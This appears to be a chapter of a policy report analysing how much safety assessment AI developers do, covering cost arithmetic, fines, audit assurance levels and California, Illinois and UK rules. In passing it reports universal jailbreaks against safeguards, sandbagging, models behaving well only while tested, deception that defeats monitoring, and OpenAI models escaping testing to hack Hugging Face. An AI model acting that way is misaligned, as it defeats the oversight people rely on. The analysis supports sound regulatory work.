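
Developers don't always choose the lower grade. Anthropic added precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from chemical and biological weapons was low. Nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The safeguards took a great deal of effort to build and included classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests), limits on access and tighter security. Bengio and colleagues record that several other companies took similar precautions in 2025.

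This is good evidence against the simplest version of the economic argument, in which a developer always prefers the cheaper classification, but weaker evidence about assurance effort. By treating Opus 4 as dangerous, Anthropic no longer had to prove that it wasn't, which might have taken years. When safeguards cost less than a convincing inability argument, caution also saves money. The next level of safeguards would have been far more expensive, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before reaching it. Developers may well be much less cautious when the higher grade is too expensive.

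OpenAI's work on GPT-5.3-Codex fits this pattern. After the company accepted the High rating, outside testers spent 3,526 hours attacking one of its main misuse safeguards, which they tested with earlier models. They found six universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat the safeguard across many requests. OpenAI decided that its other protections were strong enough for it to go ahead and fix these later. The UK's AI Security Institute then found another universal jailbreak in about ten hours of manual work. So the higher rating led to more testing, though hours are a poor measure of what the testing achieved.

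Concern for reputation probably also discourages developers from doing too little. A month after OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). But the public can punish only the failures it hears about. If a company skips a test and no accident follows, its reputation doesn't suffer, and it may conclude that the test was unnecessary.

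Liability has a similar limit, and it affects large and small firms differently. Gallagher puts OpenAI's value at $730 billion, so OpenAI could pay for $10 billion of harm. The main question is whether victims could prove that its model was responsible. A start-up with $50 million in assets could pay for only 0.5% of the same harm. In the earlier calculation, it would spend nothing on prevention, however good the evidence against it. Lawsuits therefore do least to discipline the developers that stand to gain the most relief from proportionality. For a harm of $10 trillion, every developer would be in the start-up's position, because none could pay for all of it.

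### Whether fixed rules do better

A regulator who doesn't trust developers' estimates could instead require the same work for every covered model. Whether that is better depends largely on how many of the models are dangerous.

Suppose there are ten models. Each dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and each safer one has a 0.01% chance. Testing works as before. With honest grading, developers spend $15 million on each dangerous model and nothing on the others, whose expected harm is $1 million each. With understated grading, they spend $3.5 million on each dangerous model. Under a fixed rule, they spend $15 million on each of the ten. The table gives the total cost of testing and expected harm.

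| Dangerous models out of ten | Honest grading | Understated grading | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $29 million | $62 million | $155 million |
| 3 | $67 million | $167 million | $165 million |
| 5 | $105 million | $272 million | $175 million |

If only one model in ten is dangerous, grading costs society much less than the fixed rule, even when risk is badly understated, because the fixed rule wastes $135 million on the nine safer models. The fixed rule is slightly better when three models in ten are dangerous and much better when five are. This suggests using fixed requirements for the leading laboratories' newest models and grading for ordinary releases, where a regulator can tolerate some understatement.

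The comparison is generous to the fixed rule because it assumes that developers spend the $15 million well. A firm can meet a testing rule minimally, with inexperienced staff, easy questions and a report that nobody reads. If only a third of the required spending did any good, the fixed rule would cost $263 million with three dangerous models and $336 million with five, which is worse than understated grading in both cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that even independent audits could become a "checkbox exercise" if nobody maintains their quality. Developers still have an incentive to do too little under a rule, but it affects how well they do the work rather than how much they do.

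Rules do make some failures easier to see. Anyone could compare xAI's 71.9% with its limit of 50%, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on what OpenAI meant by its wording and on an ability OpenAI can't test properly. But an easily checked limit may be based on the wrong measure. AI Lab Watch argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, because it measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it to. It argues that a model with harmful aims of its own could pass by behaving well during the test. A developer could also train a model to do well on MASK, which would make the score even less informative. If xAI's limit had been a legal rule, a regulator could have fined the company for Grok Code Fast 1 and approved Grok 4.1 without learning much about whether either model was dangerous.

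## Checks on the developer's choice of depth

A developer that underrates its model's risk can save money by doing less assurance work. Regulators can check the rating or make a false one unprofitable, but each check costs money, which reduces the savings that proportionality was meant to bring.

We can compare these costs more easily using the earlier screening example, in which a full test cost $1 million and a light test cost $20,000. Screening saved $84 million because, on average, 86 of the 100 models skipped the full test. An average of 0.5 dangerous models were among those 86.

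### Deep assessment by default

A regulator can require the full assessment for every covered model unless the developer justifies doing less, much as the EU code makes state-of-the-art methods the default. This matters most for a model that has no known danger but little evidence about its risks, because its developer could otherwise call it low-risk without finding better evidence or doing the full assessment.

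Suppose each justification costs $50,000 to write and review, and the developers of 15 of the 86 models can't justify a lighter assessment because the models are too unfamiliar. The 86 justifications then cost $4.3 million and the 15 extra full tests cost $15 million, together 23% of the saving. Most of those 15 models will turn out to be harmless, but a light test is most likely to miss something in an unfamiliar model.

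The default works only if the regulator sometimes rejects a developer's justification. If reviewers approve everything, consultants will soon sell developers a standard one. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw negative conclusions about a company when it withholds access without a good reason. A regulator could treat missing test results the same way.

### A minimum for every release

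A minimum level of assurance stops a developer from doing almost nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends its lowest level of audit as the minimum for frontier AI, which it defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It estimates, very loosely, that such an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. Auditing all 86 models would cost $26 million to $52 million, or 31% to 61% of the saving. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would pay 6% to 12% of that revenue to audit one model.

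The paper accepts that some small start-ups might abandon a product because they couldn't manage even a low-level audit. It suggests that regulators with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions, but someone would again have to judge the model's risk.

A published light test with a fixed amount of time and standard tools would be a much cheaper minimum. The stricter conditions would make under-elicitation harder, and if they added $30,000 per model, they would use only 3% of the saving.

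But no affordable minimum does much about the most harmful shortfalls. A $500,000 minimum changes nothing in the earlier example, where a developer spends $3.5 million on a dangerous model but should spend $15 million. Some developers might even do less than before if they took the minimum as a sign of what the regulator expects.

### Confirming the rating before the assessment starts

An outsider could check the developer's risk rating before anyone decides how deep the assessment should be. If the check happens later, the developer will already have chosen its tests and release date, and will resist a higher rating more strongly.

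The cheapest check is to repeat the light test. When developers run it badly, an average of 87.5 models pass, two of them dangerous. If an outsider retested those models for $20,000 each and elicited their abilities properly, the retest would catch about 1.5 of the two dangerous models. Including full tests for the models caught, this would cost $3.25 million, or about 4% of the saving. That is excellent value if careless testing is the main problem, but the retest would not catch dangers that even a well-run light test misses. The true cost is also probably higher, since an outsider may need a version of the model without its safeguards and staff who know how to test it.

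*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It would instead have federal agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners inside the companies would verify the safeguards.

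Under this proposal, developers couldn't draw the boundaries between levels to suit their own models, but somebody would still have to work out which level a new model belongs to. Classifying a pathogen is usually easier, because scientists have often studied its effects before a laboratory orders a sample.

Examiners working inside a company could help check its choice of depth. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that this allows deeper and more flexible assessment of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

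Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that outside scrutiny increase with risk, but that governments test every model at the true frontier before release, because its capabilities may be new and its risks poorly understood. Under this mixed system, nobody would have to rate a frontier model's risk before deciding whether to test it, and regulators could keep graded assessment for other models.

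### Random deep checks and the size of fines

A regulator can also choose some low-rated models at random and test them fully. As the screening example showed, ten such checks would seldom find a dangerous model. Their main value is deterrence, because a developer that cuts corners can't know whether the regulator will choose its model.

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if

*q* × *F* ≥ *S*,

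where *q* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the shortfall, *F* is the fine and *S* is the saving. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected fine is $250,000, so it deters only savings up to that amount. The developer that understated its risk tenfold in the previous section saved $11.5 million. Deterring it would take a fine of $46 million.

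The table shows how the regulator can trade checks against fines, assuming that every check on an underrated model leads to a fine.

| Share of low-rated models checked | Cost of checks | Share of the $84 million saving used up | Fine needed to deter an $11.5 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.3 million | 5% | $230 million |
| 10% | $8.6 million | 10% | $115 million |
| 25% | $21.5 million | 26% | $46 million |
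| 50% | $43 million | 51% | $23 million |

If the regulator could prove only half of the violations it found, every fine in the table would have to double. Violations may be especially hard to prove when developers write their own standards, as the disputes over OpenAI's wording suggest.

Large fines deter only firms that can pay them, so they can't fully replace checks, even if they cost less. A start-up with $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so if the chance of detection is 25%, no fine would deter it from cutting assurance to save more than $2.5 million. Fines also do little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer doesn't know it is making them.

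Other penalties can matter more than a $1 million fine. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover comes to $150 million for a laboratory with $5 billion in revenue. That would deter the laboratory from seeking the $11.5 million saving even if the chance of detection were only 8%. The EU can also restrict sales. If a model earns $45 million in profit a month, a one-month suspension plus a $1 million fine costs the developer $46 million, the penalty needed to offset the saving at a 25% chance of detection.

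The fine can be smaller if the developer also expects to pay for harm. In the earlier example, that expected payment reduced the developer's net gain to $7 million, so a fine of $28 million would be enough.

Competition, however, strengthens the incentive to choose a shallow assessment. If a shallow assessment also lets the developer release that $45 million-a-month model one month sooner, the developer's gain rises from $11.5 million to $56.5 million, and the necessary fine rises to $226 million. For a leading laboratory, the time saved could easily be worth more than the money saved on testing.

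### Events that reopen an assessment

A correct low rating can become wrong when the developer gives the model new tools, loosens a filter or trains it further. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching how often auditors review something to how fast it changes. They would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look at training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and automatically monitor the behaviour of deployed models. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions changed.

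There is no agreed threshold for how much a model can change before its assessment is reopened. Whatever the threshold, regulators should measure change from the last fully assessed version. In the earlier example of 15% updates under a 20% limit, the second update would then bring the total gain to 32% and reopen the assessment.

A trigger that reopens assessments too easily can use up much of the saving. Suppose developers update each of the 86 low-rated models once a month and the trigger wrongly fires on 5% of updates. Within a year, 46% of the models (1 − 0.95^12) would have at least one unnecessary reassessment. If each affected model needed one full test, the tests would cost about $40 million, nearly half the saving. With a 1% error rate, they would cost about $10 million. A short review before any full test would reduce both figures.

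Reopening an assessment also achieves much less once a developer has published a model's weights, so for such models a regulator has to rely more on checks made before release.

### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, auditors see more information, spend more time and accept fewer claims without checking them.

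| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's internal workings; samples of training and test logs; safety cases; records of decisions; staff across several teams | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
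| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

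At AAL-1, auditors can conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyber-attacks. At AAL-2, they repeat a sample of the company's own tests, confirm that the model they tested is the one in use, and look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. At AAL-3, they would follow training runs and release decisions as they happened. An AAL-4 audit would have to work even if the company were determined to cheat, and could help verify an international treaty.

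In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible without further research.

The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favourable. For example, an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

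The paper recommends choosing a level by weighing the cost of the audit against the consequences of a wrong conclusion, but gives no formula. It favours higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. Beyond the AAL-1 minimum, it recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. It also says that auditors' access should be proportional to how risky people believe a system is before the audit. The choice of level is therefore circular in the same way as the choice of how deeply to assess a model.

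AAL-1 is a weak check on a developer that understates risk, because its auditors take the developer's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 auditors can detect cherry-picked test results, but each audit costs $1 million or more. Confirming all 86 low ratings with AAL-2 audits would cost at least $86 million, more than the entire saving. A regulator would have to reserve these audits for a sample of models or for the developers it worries about most.

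Auditing a whole company spreads the cost across its releases. If one $1 million audit covers a laboratory's 20 releases, it costs $50,000 per release, although a start-up with one model would still pay the full amount. A company-wide audit can also find risks that an audit of one model would miss. According to the paper, auditors might examine a well-controlled flagship product while the company uses a riskier model internally.

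### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

AI developers usually choose their own outside assessors, and some pay them. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment should never depend on an audit's result, but notes that this isn't enough if the auditor hopes for more work. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep the client for another five years. If a critical report raised the chance of losing the client from 10% to 40%, it would cost the auditor an expected $1.5 million, which is more than its fee for the audit.

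In other industries, a common test of independence is whether one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees. If all its clients pay the same amount, a firm needs at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least 11 to keep each below 10%. There may not be enough leading AI developers for several specialist auditors to meet either limit, so the paper suggests that AI auditing might need a higher one. It also recommends a waiting period for people who move between audit firms and developers, and proposes an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the US created for financial auditors after Enron collapsed.

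Another solution is to have someone other than the developer pay for the assurance. The paper says AAL-3 should require this, and lists insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry levy as possible sources of funding. It doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best.

Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they have a good reason to estimate it accurately. But an insurer with a $100 million policy bears only 1% of a $10 billion disaster, so it may care much more about frequent small losses. Audits funded by a levy on developers avoid this problem. If ten developers, each with $5 billion in revenue, paid 0.05% of it, they would raise $25 million, enough for 25 audits at $1 million each. The regulator could then assign the auditors so that no developer chose its own.

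### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois goes further than California by requiring large frontier developers to have independent audits from 2028. With one audit a year, the next audit will come six months after a model's release on average. The audits could therefore expose a shallow assessment, but often too late to prevent a dangerous release.

California's two auditing laws of September 2026 govern who may carry out audits. SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, which are auditors the state recognises as having expertise in AI risk. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors can't audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

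SB 813 doesn't require any developer to have an audit. The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly rules out making an audit a condition of developing or operating an AI system. A press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements".

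SB 813 gives developers one reason to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A developer that fears lawsuits might therefore pay for an audit, but a start-up with few assets has less to lose and so less reason to pay for one.

The law lets developers pay verification organisations at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An organisation could still favour a developer to win repeat business, although the state must consider conflicts of interest when it decides whether to suspend or remove an organisation. Each organisation must report annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but the law doesn't require these reports to include findings about particular models.

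OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create separate California rules while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by directing the state to accept, where practicable, reports that companies have already prepared for similar requirements.

SB 813 gives the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verification organisations, but Governor Gavin Newsom brought the deadline forward to May 2027 in *Executive Order N-9-26*, which he signed nine days after the bill. The order also asks for advice on whether to require large developers to host these organisations in their laboratories and to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified. The scheme is voluntary, and either requirement would make it a check on the developer's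 own judgement.

### Acceptable risk in Britain

Britain has well-regarded evaluators but no law for them to enforce. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) identifies ten gaps in the country's approach to AI safety. Among them, the UK hasn't defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and developers don't have to provide evidence of safety before release. The committee also found no independent verification of safety claims, no power to stop a release and too few safeguards for releases that can't be reversed.

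The missing definition is a basic problem for proportionality because the evidence a developer needs depends on how much risk the law allows. If one developer assumes the law allows a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year and another assumes one in a million, the second needs about 100 times as many failure-free trials. Both could honestly call their work proportionate, and an inspector would have no standard for choosing between them.

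The committee recommends several measures together, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Because the duty is goal-based, it would need a definition of acceptable risk to work well. The committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts, which would at least take one important choice away from the developer.

The AI Security Institute isn't a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. The committee points out that this arrangement doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says it isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

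On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four principles for AI safety, including checks by independent experts who might work inside the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Outsiders can't easily judge a check if the company controls what they can read, though some redactions protect real secrets. Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation, and they don't yet bind any developer.

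### Whether regulators have enough staff

Judging depth case by case takes people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding.

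Ordinary regulators are usually in a weaker position. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* says that many British regulators lack the resources, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI in their sectors. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment as it implements SB 53.

If each of the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit works 44 weeks a year, the unit has 1,584 weeks of staff time. A quick review by two people over two weeks takes four weeks of staff time, so the unit could do almost 400 a year. A thorough review by ten people over 13 weeks takes 130, so the unit could do only 12 a year, and it also has other duties.

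A unit of that size could therefore decide how deeply to assess each release, but it couldn't check whether most developers then did the work properly. It would also have to decide quickly and rely heavily on documents the developers wrote. A persuasive developer with a large legal team would have an advantage over a less experienced one with an equally safe model.

Outside auditors can do some of the checking. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, there are probably enough potential recruits to cover most frontier developers at the lower assurance levels, but the industry couldn't immediately meet demand for the highest levels. Regulators would also compete with audit firms and AI laboratories for the same experts. More money would help, but regulators can't hire experienced evaluators faster than the field trains them, so for the next few years they will probably have to leave many low ratings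 unchecked.
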